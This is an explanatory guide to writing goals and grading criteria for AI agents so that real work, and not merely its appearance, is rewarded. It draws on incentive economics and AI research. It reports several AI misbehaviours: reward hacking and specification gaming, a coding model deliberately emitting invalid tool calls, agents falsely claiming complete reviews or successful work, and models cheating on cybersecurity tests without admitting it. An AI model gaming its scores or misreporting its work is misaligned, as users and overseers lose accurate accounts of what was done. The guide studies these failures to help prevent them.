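# Writing goals and evaluation criteria for AI agents so that finished work is rewarded, not work that looks finished

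## What an agent is asked to do and what it is scored on

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can search a database, run a program, send an email or issue a payment, then use the result to choose its next action, sometimes for dozens of steps before it writes a closing message. A person describes the task in words, and another person, a program or a second language model later scores how well the agent did.

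Writing objectives and evaluation criteria for agents means making the score reflect what the person wanted. This is difficult because the easiest things to score are signs of finished work, such as a closed ticket, a passing test, a ticked list or a confident last message, and an agent can produce any of these without doing the work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent booking a flight. The agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

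### Where the scores arrive

Some scores change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the model attempts a task and a grader turns the attempt into a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Then the model tries again, many times over. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, a robotics paper from the laboratory DeepMind, write the quantity that training maximises as

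J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ r(xₜ, uₜ) ]

θ stands for the parameters, xₜ for what the agent observes at step t, uₜ for the action it takes and r for the reward. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and E means the average over attempts. The same scheme applies to a language-model agent, whose actions are text and tool calls. The designer's goal enters the formula only through r, so training does not push the agent towards anything r leaves out.

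A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with graders, influences the developers rather than changing the model's parameters directly. Developers read the score, then rewrite a prompt, swap a tool or choose a different version of the model, and run the benchmark again. Anthropic describes such tests as giving a team "a hill to climb". It also points out that the tests measure the model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls, so improving either can raise the score. A team that spends months keeping whatever raised the score will end up with a product shaped by the benchmark.

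A grader can also serve as a stopping rule while the agent works. Anthropic's documentation page *Define outcomes* describes one such arrangement. The user writes a list of criteria. A separate grader, which does not share the agent's working context, marks the result against each criterion and returns its explanation to the agent, which then revises the work. The loop ends when the grader returns "satisfied" or the agent reaches a limit on rounds, three by default and twenty at most. In a worked example from Anthropic, an agent drafts a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The grader finds that the brief cites a press-release exhibit instead of a 10-K (the annual report that American companies file with their regulator), and the agent finds the right document. This feedback improves that brief but does not change the model's parameters, so the next run starts without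 the correction unless somebody adds it to the instructions.

Dashboards are even further from the model. They count what happened in the last week or month, and managers use them to decide whether to give the agent more or fewer customers.

A company can, however, collect scores from live use and train on them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with its coding model Composer and calls it real-time RL. At first Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit invalid calls deliberately, because discarded examples were never penalized. Whether a score changes the model therefore depends on whether the company feeds it back into training. A bad criterion in a stopping rule harms the runs that use it, but the same criterion used as a reward changes the model's parameters and so affects every later run.

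### The upside-down brick

In the classic example, from 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when the reward was 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers therefore added a reward of 0.25 for grasping the brick and kept the full 1.0 for stacking. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that it could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

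The reasoning is sound for the brick as a whole. But at one stage of the design, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick over.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retell the case and identify the reference point as the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is flipped. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. Results in the robot paper support this, because the trained arm eventually stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions, so the method could learn the task. They suggest a fuller specification that also requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom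 face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

*Specification gaming* left the impression that the reward grew with height. A LessWrong reader asked why, in that case, the arm did not place the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have been higher still. One of the paper's authors replied on the forum that the reward was a fixed amount, given once the bottom face was more than 3 cm up, and that flipping the brick was just an easier way to get it. The simpler version still circulates, for example in University of Illinois course slides that give the reward as the height of the bottom plane. The correction makes the case more like office work. An agent scored on whether a ticket is marked "resolved" also gets a fixed reward for meeting a threshold, and gains nothing by doing more.

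### An invented refund agent

Suppose an online shop puts an agent in charge of refund requests. This example and its figures are invented. The agent can read orders, look up the returns policy, issue refunds through the payment provider, write to customers and set the status of a ticket. Its full instruction is "resolve refund requests".

In one month, the agent receives 1,000 requests and marks 900 resolved, telling each of those customers that the refund has gone through. The other 100 stay open for the staff. The payment records show the right refund in 792 of the 900 cases. In the other 108, or 12% of the requests marked resolved, the refund is missing or wrong.

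The manager's dashboard shows a resolution rate of 90%. The count is accurate, since the agent marked 900 of 1,000 tickets as resolved.

One of the 108 customers receives a polite message confirming her refund, and her ticket is closed, but the correct amount never appears on her card statement. For the first few days she has no reason to suspect a problem, because refunds take time. If she writes again, the shop's system opens a new ticket, and closing it counts as another resolution.

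The accountant finds 792 correct refunds in the payment records, which is 79.2% of all requests and well below the manager's figure. But the accountant cannot tell from these records alone that the shop has told 108 people something false. Someone would have to compare the resolved tickets with the payments line by line to find that out, and nobody in this shop has that job.

Real dashboards can rely on similar signs. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, or leaves without asking for further help. A reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough to confirm. This is a fair way to measure whether an answer satisfied someone, but it would be a poor way to measure whether money moved, because the customer says thank you before she can know. Intercom's report template does at least list the assumed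 and confirmed rates separately, so a manager can see what share of resolutions was counted only because the customer left without asking for more help.

A better design can be simple. In Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent, the grader checks that the ticket's status is "resolved" and that the refund's status is "processed". The invented shop checks only the ticket's status.

### The terms

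The *objective* is the state of affairs that the organisation wants, whether or not anyone measures it. For the shop it is that customers who are owed money have the right amount back. A *criterion* is a written condition that work must meet to count as done, for instance that the payment record shows a refund of the amount owed. The two can come apart. A refund to a card account that the customer has since closed could meet this criterion and still miss the objective. It can also go the other way, with a criterion rejecting good work: Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the policy, and that the result was better for the user. (The airline might have had its own view, which is a reason to write down whose objective it is.)

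A *contract* here is a written statement agreed before work starts. It sets out the objective, the criteria, the limits on what the agent may do, the evidence it must supply and what it should do when it cannot finish. It need not be a legal document. The invented shop has a one-line instruction instead.

A *grader* is whatever assigns the score, which can be a program, a person or a language model. At the shop, the score comes from the ticket status, which the agent sets, so the agent grades its own work. Graders use checks and rubrics. A *check* is a test that a program runs on the work or on the state of a system, such as comparing the refund with the order total. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model applies by judgement, such as whether the message to the customer was clear. A *held-out test* is a check that the agent cannot see while it works. A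 *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results during a task.

A grader's *false accept rate* is the share of bad work that it passes, and its *false reject rate* is the share of good work that it fails. A grader that passes 5 of 50 bad refunds has a false accept rate of 10%. The shop's 12% is instead the share of accepted work that turned out to be bad, which also depends on how much of the submitted work was bad.

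Four more terms name ways in which the work, the report and the score can part company.

*Apparent completion*, the broadest of these, is work that looks finished but does not meet the objective, whether or not the agent claims anything about it. For example, an agent might attach a neatly filled-in refund form and a case summary to the ticket, then stop, and a hurried reviewer would think the case was finished.

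*False success* is a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts, as in the 108 tickets. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. In an honest failure, by contrast, the agent says it could not do the task or hands it to a person.

An *overclaim* is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or on whether the task succeeded. Suppose the refund agent writes that it consulted the returns policy and refunded £40. If the customer received the correct amount but the trajectory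 contains no look-up of the policy, the report is an overclaim but not a false success. A false success can also occur without an overclaim, for example when the agent accurately passes on the payment tool's report that the refund went through, but the bank rejects the payment an hour later.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that does not serve the objective. It is also called specification gaming, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives reward hacking as the usual term in reinforcement learning. An agent can do it without making any false statements. If the shop rewarded its agent for the number of tickets closed, the agent could open three tickets for one request, issue one correct refund and close all three.

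None of these terms fits a correct refund that the agent issued without verifying who was asking. Advani calls this "corrupt success", a term borrowed from other researchers. Such cases are why a contract needs to specify limits as well as results.

To fix the problem, the owner of the invented shop first needs to understand why a score based on closed tickets would push an agent to close them, and how to tell a finished refund from one that only looks finished. Then she can write the contract. Next she has to decide which records a program can check, and who or what will judge the parts a program can't, such as the tone of a message. She also needs a score for requests the agent honestly leaves open, or it will learn to leave none open. She should test the criteria on cases whose answers she already knows before relying on them, and keep auditing them afterwards. She should use them as a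 training reward last, because training will build any mistakes in them into the model.

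## Why scoring visible completion changes what agents do

The owner of the invented shop wanted refunds but scored closed tickets. Managers made the same mistake with people long before AI agents existed, and in 1975 Steven Kerr called it "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". A later study of *performance measure congruity*, roughly the fit between a measure and the organisation's goals, connects Kerr's phrase to economic research on when such a mismatch does harm, and how much.

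*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the central model. Its first example is teachers' pay. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores argue that teachers will neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. A footnote adds the cruder case of a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

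### Two kinds of work and one score

A small version of the model shows the mechanism. A worker puts effort v into the part of a job that the employer can measure and effort u into the part that the employer can't. Effort costs the worker (v + u)²/2, so each extra hour is more tiring than the last, whichever part it goes to. The employer pays α for each unit of visible work. The worker's gain is

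αv − (v + u)²/2

An extra unit of u adds nothing to the pay and still tires the worker, so the worker sets u = 0. An extra unit of v adds α to the pay, but the strain offsets v + u of that gain, so the worker increases v until v + u = α. For every positive α, the worker therefore chooses v = α and u = 0.

Suppose the job needs both visible work, v, and unseen work, u, so its value to the employer is v × u. For the invented refund agent, v might be setting the status and writing the confirmation, and u might be making sure that the right amount reached the card. If u is zero, doubling the rate of pay, α, doubles the visible work but leaves the value at zero.

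Setting α to zero does not help yet, because this worker then does nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom avoid that by assuming that people like some work and need incentives only beyond a certain amount. If the cost is (v + u − 1)²/2, a worker on a fixed wage will willingly put in one unit of effort and doesn't mind how it is split between v and u. The employer asks for an even split and gets a value of ¼. If the employer then adds even a tiny bonus for v, the worker moves to v = 1 + α and u = 0, and the value drops to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general form of this for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, some of which is essential. The best contract in their model is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality.

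The sudden drop depends on the two kinds of effort being perfect substitutes. When they are not, and the worker does some unmeasured work anyway, the best rate for a worker who doesn't mind risk is

α = Bᵥ − Bᵤ × (Cᵤᵥ / Cᵤᵤ)

Bᵥ and Bᵤ are the value of a little more visible work and a little more invisible work, respectively. Cᵤᵥ is how much doing more visible work raises the cost of extra invisible work, and Cᵤᵤ is how much doing more invisible work raises that same cost. If the two kinds of work compete for time, Cᵤᵥ is positive and the employer should pay less for visible work, possibly even a negative rate. If one makes the other easier, Cᵤᵥ is negative and the employer should pay more for visible work.

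That second case is encouraging for anyone writing criteria, because an agent has to read the order before it can produce a correct entry in the payment records. Rewarding the correct entry therefore also rewards the reading, whereas rewarding a "resolved" ticket does not, since an agent can set that status without reading anything.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other remedies. An employer can forbid the competing activity instead of paying for the neglected one, or can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The shop could do both by removing the agent's permission to close tickets and giving that step to someone who looks at the payments.

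### A score that rewards the wrong cases

Effort can be misdirected even when the tasks do not compete. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that pay based on something other than the employer's objective generally fails to produce the best effort, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe his model, the worker misallocates effort across situations. The worker puts in more effort where it improves the measured result, which may not be where it most helps the employer.

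An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A unit of effort on simple refund requests is worth 1 to the shop and earns the worker 3 points, while a unit on disputed requests is worth 3 and earns 1 point. Effort e on either kind costs the worker e²/2, and doing more of one doesn't make the other harder. If the shop pays α per point, the worker puts 3α into simple requests and α into disputed ones. That work is worth 6α and costs 5α², so the net value is highest at α = 0.6, where it is 1.8. If the worker had instead put 1 into simple requests and 3 into disputed ones, in line with their worth to the shop, the net value would have been 5.

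So the best bonus on this score captures 36% of what was possible, which is better than no bonus, unlike in the builder's case. But above α = 1.2 the scheme does more harm than good, and no choice of α corrects the underlying problem, which is that the score favours the wrong requests. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) identifies two properties that determine how useful a measure is, its distortion and its risk. The problem here is distortion. More data can reduce noise in a measure, but it won't stop points from going to the wrong work.

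### What effort means for a language model

A language model earns no wage and does not get tired, so the nearest equivalent of the cost term is a limit on resources. Developers cap the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the number of tool calls or the running time. Under a cap, tokens that the refund agent uses to reread the payment record are not available for the next request. Some developers also lower the reward when an answer is long. If checking the payment lengthens the answer and the grader never looks at the payment, checking lowers the reward, and training will tend to remove the check.

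An agent can also learn to neglect the unmeasured part of a task when computation is plentiful. If attempts score the same with and without the check, the reward does not favor keeping it. The check may still persist, because training reinforces every step in a successful attempt, useful or not. The result u = 0 is therefore too strong for a trained model.

The comparison is even weaker in a few other places. A human on a fixed wage may do careful work out of pride or habit. A model learns nothing from a constant reward, so the equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave a task out of training and rely on whatever earlier training produced, such as a tendency to follow instructions. That can be a good choice. In the small model, v is real but incomplete work, whereas an agent can write "resolved" in one tool call without doing any work. Holmstrom and Milgrom do allow for this, and mention the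 manipulation of accounting figures. Finally, a dashboard score doesn't reward the agent while it works, so the economics of incentives applies best to the training process, or to the developers who keep whatever raised the score.

### Applying the model to AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, take the economic model over almost whole. Their agent divides a fixed budget of computation among N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and tone, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight:

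scored dimension: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unscored dimension: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here wᵢ is how much the designer cares about dimension i, and rᵢ is how much the score rewards it. λ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far the score, rather than the designer's aims, governs the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation.

An unscored dimension has no r term, so its weight is low relative to its importance, and the agent gives it less of the budget than the designer would. The paper's proof of this, which assumes that effort has diminishing returns, is sound. Dividing each weight by wᵢ gives the paper's "distortion index". A developer could estimate this index before release to see what an agent is likely to neglect.

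Wang and Huang present their assumptions as ones that no alignment researcher could deny, but the assumption that evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality needs more care. They argue that one overall score is the worst case, since a single number cannot control many dimensions. But in their own model the designer's objective is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score that rose and fell with that sum would distort nothing. Distortion arises when a score fails to respond to something important, and a single number can respond to several things. The amount in a payment record, for example, will be wrong if the agent misreads the order, the returns policy or the currency.

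The index can also mislead about dimensions that the evaluation covers. According to Wang and Huang, an agent will neglect any scored dimension that counts for less in the score than it is worth to the designer. But suppose two dimensions are equally important, the score counts only the first, at half its true value, λ is ½, and quality is the square root of effort. The agent's weights on the two dimensions are then 0.75 and 0.5, and it spends 69% of its budget on the first, where the designer wanted 50%. This happens because only relative weights matter when the budget is fixed, and the second dimension earns no score.

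The paper's boldest claim is that reward hacking grows without limit as agents gain tools. With T tools there are roughly T²/2 pairs that might interact badly, and evaluation budgets rarely grow that fast, so the share of pairs covered plausibly shrinks towards zero. But in the paper's model, a smaller share does not necessarily mean more harm. Suppose again that all dimensions matter equally, λ is ½, and the score rewards one dimension at its true value. The designer loses 5.1% of the attainable value when there are two dimensions, but only 0.5% when there are 101 and still only one is scored, because the agent divides almost all its effort as the designer would. If λ is 0.99, so that the agent responds to almost nothing but the score, the same change raises the loss from 29% to 80%.

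Whether more tools make an agent less trustworthy depends on how well it does the things nobody scores. One could test this by giving the same model more and more tools and checking its work on dimensions outside the evaluation. Wang and Huang propose this experiment but report no results from it.

### When a higher score can mean worse work

The economic models concern an agent that has already settled on its best response. Training passes through many intermediate behaviours, and a developer would like to know that each rise in the score is at least not a step backwards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn that wish into a definition. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the average total reward that it earns. Two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set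 of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Three hypothetical policies for the refund agent show how easily such a pair occurs. The score is the share of tickets closed, and the true value is the share of the money owed to customers that they receive.

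| Policy | Tickets closed | Money returned |
|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0% | 0% |
| B: refund only the larger half of the requests | 50% | 80% |
| C: refund every request correctly | 100% | 100% |

Both measures rank C above B and B above A, so the score is unhackable among these three policies. But an agent can also choose between policies at random. If it follows C with probability 65% each morning and A otherwise, on average it closes 65% of tickets and returns 65% of the money. This mixed policy scores higher than B but returns less money to customers.

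Skalse and colleagues use the same step in their general argument, which considers all random mixtures of the best and worst policies. Policy B matches the 80% mixture in money and the 50% mixture in tickets, so the two measures disagree on whether B is better than any mixture between 50% and 80%. Such disagreements are ruled out only if each policy matches the same mixture on both measures, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically. For the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are therefore unhackable only if they agree on every ranking or if one of them is constant. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. The result also holds when the set is limited to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

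That result does not hold for every restricted set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they actually do, there is a non-constant score that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean or skip each of three rooms, which its owner values equally. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe because a result the owner likes less never gets a higher score, but if only the attic is rewarded, cleaning just that room scores higher than cleaning both of the others.

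Although a safe score exists for a finite set, the score a designer is using may not be safe. Taking away a tool doesn't restore the guarantee, because the agent can still randomize among its remaining actions, and the theorem applies to those too. But taking away a tool can remove the worst outcomes, which may matter more in practice.

The definition is also very strict. It counts any reversal, however small or unlikely, including harmless ones in which some unheard-of policy would score badly but do enormous good. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They add that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Finding out how often hacking happens requires experiments that train models on flawed rewards.

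### Why nobody can write down the whole objective

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that writing a score that includes everything important cannot fully solve these problems. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that it is routinely impossible to write a complete contract, one that settles what each side owes in every possible circumstance. People fail to foresee some events, and working out and writing down the rest is not worth the time and expense. Some facts matter, but no court could verify them. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a question open until they know more.

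Designers of reward functions face close equivalents of each of these problems. They can't list every situation the agent will meet, they have limited time, and they don't know how to implement rewards for some of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also draw the multitask lesson that when other important outcomes have no measure, it may be better to reward a measurable one weakly or not at all. One of their examples, borrowed from earlier economic work, is a car-repair shop that pays mechanics for completed repairs. The mechanics may then recommend repairs that customers don't need.

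Yet people often hire each other on incomplete terms, and most jobs get done. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward covers only boxes. A person whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, that other people would hear about it, and that she would feel stupid. Courts, custom and her own conscience in effect add unwritten terms to her contract.

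Unlike the box-carrying robot, a present-day language model can often infer what a person meant, because its training text contains a great deal about vases, employers and reasonable behaviour. A human mover can also work out the unwritten term, but expects to be penalised for breaking it. A model rewarded only for boxes delivered loses no reward when it breaks the vase, even if it can infer that the employer wants the vase intact.

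Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show that a rule against disturbing anything would not be enough, because whether the vase matters depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. But it matters again if it is sacred and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will stop them recovering. No fixed rule covers all of these cases, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can consult a community's norms as cases arise. They offer this as a conjecture and a research programme, without a working design. In the meantime, a written contract can at least name the foreseeable side effects that matter and say whom the agent should ask about others.

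Human organisations can also rely on unwritten promises, such as a bonus based on a manager's judgement. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows that this judgement and objective measures can reinforce each other. Better measurement can make the working relationship more valuable, which gives the firm less reason to break its promise. An AI agent has no such promise, so a grader that relies on judgement needs a different justification, though it may still be useful.

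### What targets did to job centres and hospitals

The claim that measures become less reliable under pressure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Public services have since provided many opportunities to test this claim.

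American job training is among the best-studied examples. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) describes a federal programme in which local training centres received extra money if enough of their trainees found work or reached a certain wage. Most of the standards measured trainees' outcomes, such as how many had jobs, rather than how much the training had improved their prospects. A centre could therefore do well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway, a practice economists call cream skimming.

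Centres could also improve their results by choosing what to report and when. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied agencies that did this to get the largest award. Suppose a centre needs 60% of the trainees it reports this year to be in work, and 55 of the 100 who have finished have jobs. If it reports everyone, it misses the target, but if it holds back nine of the unemployed until next year, it reports 55 out of 91, or 60.4%, and gets the money without any more trainees having found work.

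Courty and Marschke tested whether this was only bookkeeping or also took staff time and other resources away from training, and found that it harmed the programme's true goal. This evidence bears most directly on agents, because an agent that uses steps to make a record look complete has fewer left for the work, much as in the small model with v and u.

*A General Test of Gaming*, by Courty and Marschke, turns Goodhart's idea into a procedure for detecting gaming. Gaming is hard to observe because people hide it, so the test compares the correlation between a measure and the true goal before and after the organisation starts rewarding the measure. If the correlation falls, gaming is the likely cause. Data from a public-sector organisation fitted this prediction. The invented shop could run the same test, but it would have to sample real refunds before making the closure rate a target, because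 otherwise it would have no baseline.

*The Performance of Performance Standards*, a journal article with the same title as the book, found that cream skimming, one of the feared distortions, made little difference to the programme's efficiency in either direction. The more serious problem was that the measures were only weakly related to the long-run effect of training, and sometimes negatively related to it. A centre could therefore have met its standards honestly and still have based its decisions on misleading measures.

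English health care shows that targets can have good results as well as perverse ones. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the targets the government set there in the early 2000s and, as Heckman and colleagues report, described the perverse results as "hitting the target and missing the point". But long waits for hospital treatment, which some of those targets addressed, fell sharply in the same period. Although some gaming surely accompanied the improvement, shorter waits matter a great deal to patients who need operations, and a hospital can't easily shorten waits on paper without treating somebody.

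The book's classification of bad responses allows for such mixed results. Heckman and colleagues distinguish accounting tricks that don't affect the organisation, gaming that raises the figures but does damage, and effort that does some good but would have done more elsewhere. A manager who suspects gaming when a target is met needs to know which of these has occurred, because abolishing the target in the last case would lose real gains.

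The federal job-training agency mostly revised its measures instead of abolishing them. Courty describes a cycle in which the agency set a measure, local managers learned to game it, the agency found out and rewrote it, and the managers sometimes found a new way to game it. Cursor's engineers saw a faster version of this cycle when their model learned to emit invalid tool calls. The agency had years to notice each trick, but a model in training can exploit the same flaw thousands of times before anyone reads one of its attempts.

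## How to tell finished work from work that only looks finished

Several groups of researchers have compared agents' closing messages with their trajectories and found that the messages are a poor guide to what the agents did. Reviewers will probably read the closing message first, because it takes a minute, while the trajectory may contain hundreds of tool calls.

### Reviews that skipped files

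The most thorough comparison is OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues made up of five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files. In one, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a plan for its next round of work, and in another it vets a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a company's server configuration files, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files for each task fit within every tested model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so lack of room doesn't explain a skipped file. All the tools work, and the prompts contain no pressure to cut corners. Each prompt also includes a request for the agent to report how it scoped its review.

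Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line programs. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for the three code reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

Smyth and colleagues use a program that counts a file as "touched" if the output of any tool call, by the agent or a helper agent, includes at least one line that occurs in none of the task's other files. An agent could touch a 400-line file by searching for the word "password" and getting one line back. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, agents had read less than half of the lines.

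A reviewer may have good reasons to sample, so skipping a file is not dishonest in itself, but the user needs to know about it. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each agent's final message and saved report alongside the list of untouched files, and sorted the 774 incomplete runs into three groups. The agent admitted the gap in 152 runs and left it out in 213. In the other 409, it claimed to have read files in full, although it had not touched at least one of them. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading. Only the 409 are overclaims, because an agent that doesn't mention a gap has not reported anything false.

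The program supplied what the agent had read, so the judging model only had to decide what the agent claimed. Those decisions could still be wrong, both because a claim like "I reviewed the repository" may or may not mean every file and because a Claude model was grading other Claude models along with their competitors. The split between 409 and 213 depends on these decisions, but the figure of 774 comes from the program alone.

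Models differ a good deal in how they mislead. The table gives six of the twelve, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

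Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranges from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely states a falsehood, but 54 of its reports, covering more than half of its runs, don't mention the gap. A criterion that only forbids false statements would accept those reports.

To find out whether the unread files mattered, the researchers planted between one and four defects in each task and recorded every line an agent would need to see to spot each one. They also confirmed that a model given only the relevant files would find the defect, and would stop reporting the defect once they removed it. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose lines had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the others. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

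The runs that admitted a gap did worst of all and missed 76.8%. So reviews fall short because lines go unread, and because some tasks have defects that are harder to find, rather than because the reviewer makes a false claim. But a false claim can still do harm, because a manager who believes a partial review is complete may ship the payments service instead of sending somebody back to the rest of the files.

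One possible remedy is to divide the reading among several agents. Smyth and colleagues tried this with three Claude models and three GPT models in another 1,200 runs. They required the agent to use helpers in half the runs and forbade it in the other half. In both model families, helpers raised the share of runs that touched every file, although not clearly for one of the GPT models. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. An agent's claim that its review is complete is therefore no easier to believe when it has used helpers.

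The study used only five tasks, and the researchers developed them by trying drafts on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% figure applies to long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be generalised to all agent work. Anthropic and OpenAI do seem to regard the problem as real. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models (the safety reports that accompany a release) score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

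### What users run into

OverclaimBench measures a problem that Ryan Greenblatt reported in April 2026 after working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a small research project in which he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and test some variations. The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. These were usually the harder parts, where nobody would notice the omission at once.

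He calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, across many kinds of task and possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects it reflects a jumble of habits rather than a plan to deceive, and he attributes those habits mainly to training on tasks that graders could not check properly.

Greenblatt typically got an honest answer when he asked whether the model had completed the full instructions. It immediately answered that it hadn't, a fact its report had left out. Asking works less well when the agent has broken a rule. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and found that all five cheated. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat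 on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Asking does no harm, but a reassuring answer is weak evidence.

Greenblatt's account rests on his own experience and a few conversations, without counts, and he says his usage is unusual. He gives agents very difficult tasks, many of them hard to check, and leaves them to run for long periods without supervision. He expects much less trouble in ordinary programming, where a person watches and corrects. For tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used, he put the chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that it would be virtually gone at about 45%. He thought it very likely to persist on work that experts disagree about.

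*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary use, drawing on 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents and published the logs. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a random sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

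In 22.58% of the episodes, roughly 3,640, the agent had misreported its own work. For example, it might say that a feature worked when the developer's next message said that it still failed, or that an upload or deployment had succeeded when it had not. Each episode is an occasion on which a developer objected, so the figure is not the share of all sessions or tasks that end in a false report. The study cannot count false claims that the developer believed or fixed without comment, because the log contains no objection to them. The invented shop would miss cases in the same way if it counted only the customers who wrote back to ask where their money was.

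Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of trouble per message fell, while misreporting made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. This is weak evidence that agents are getting better at code faster than they are getting better at describing it, because the growing share may partly reflect a change in where developers ran agents. They increasingly used the command line, where misreporting makes up 26.66% of episodes, instead of a code editor, where it makes up 20.36%. Within either setting alone, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

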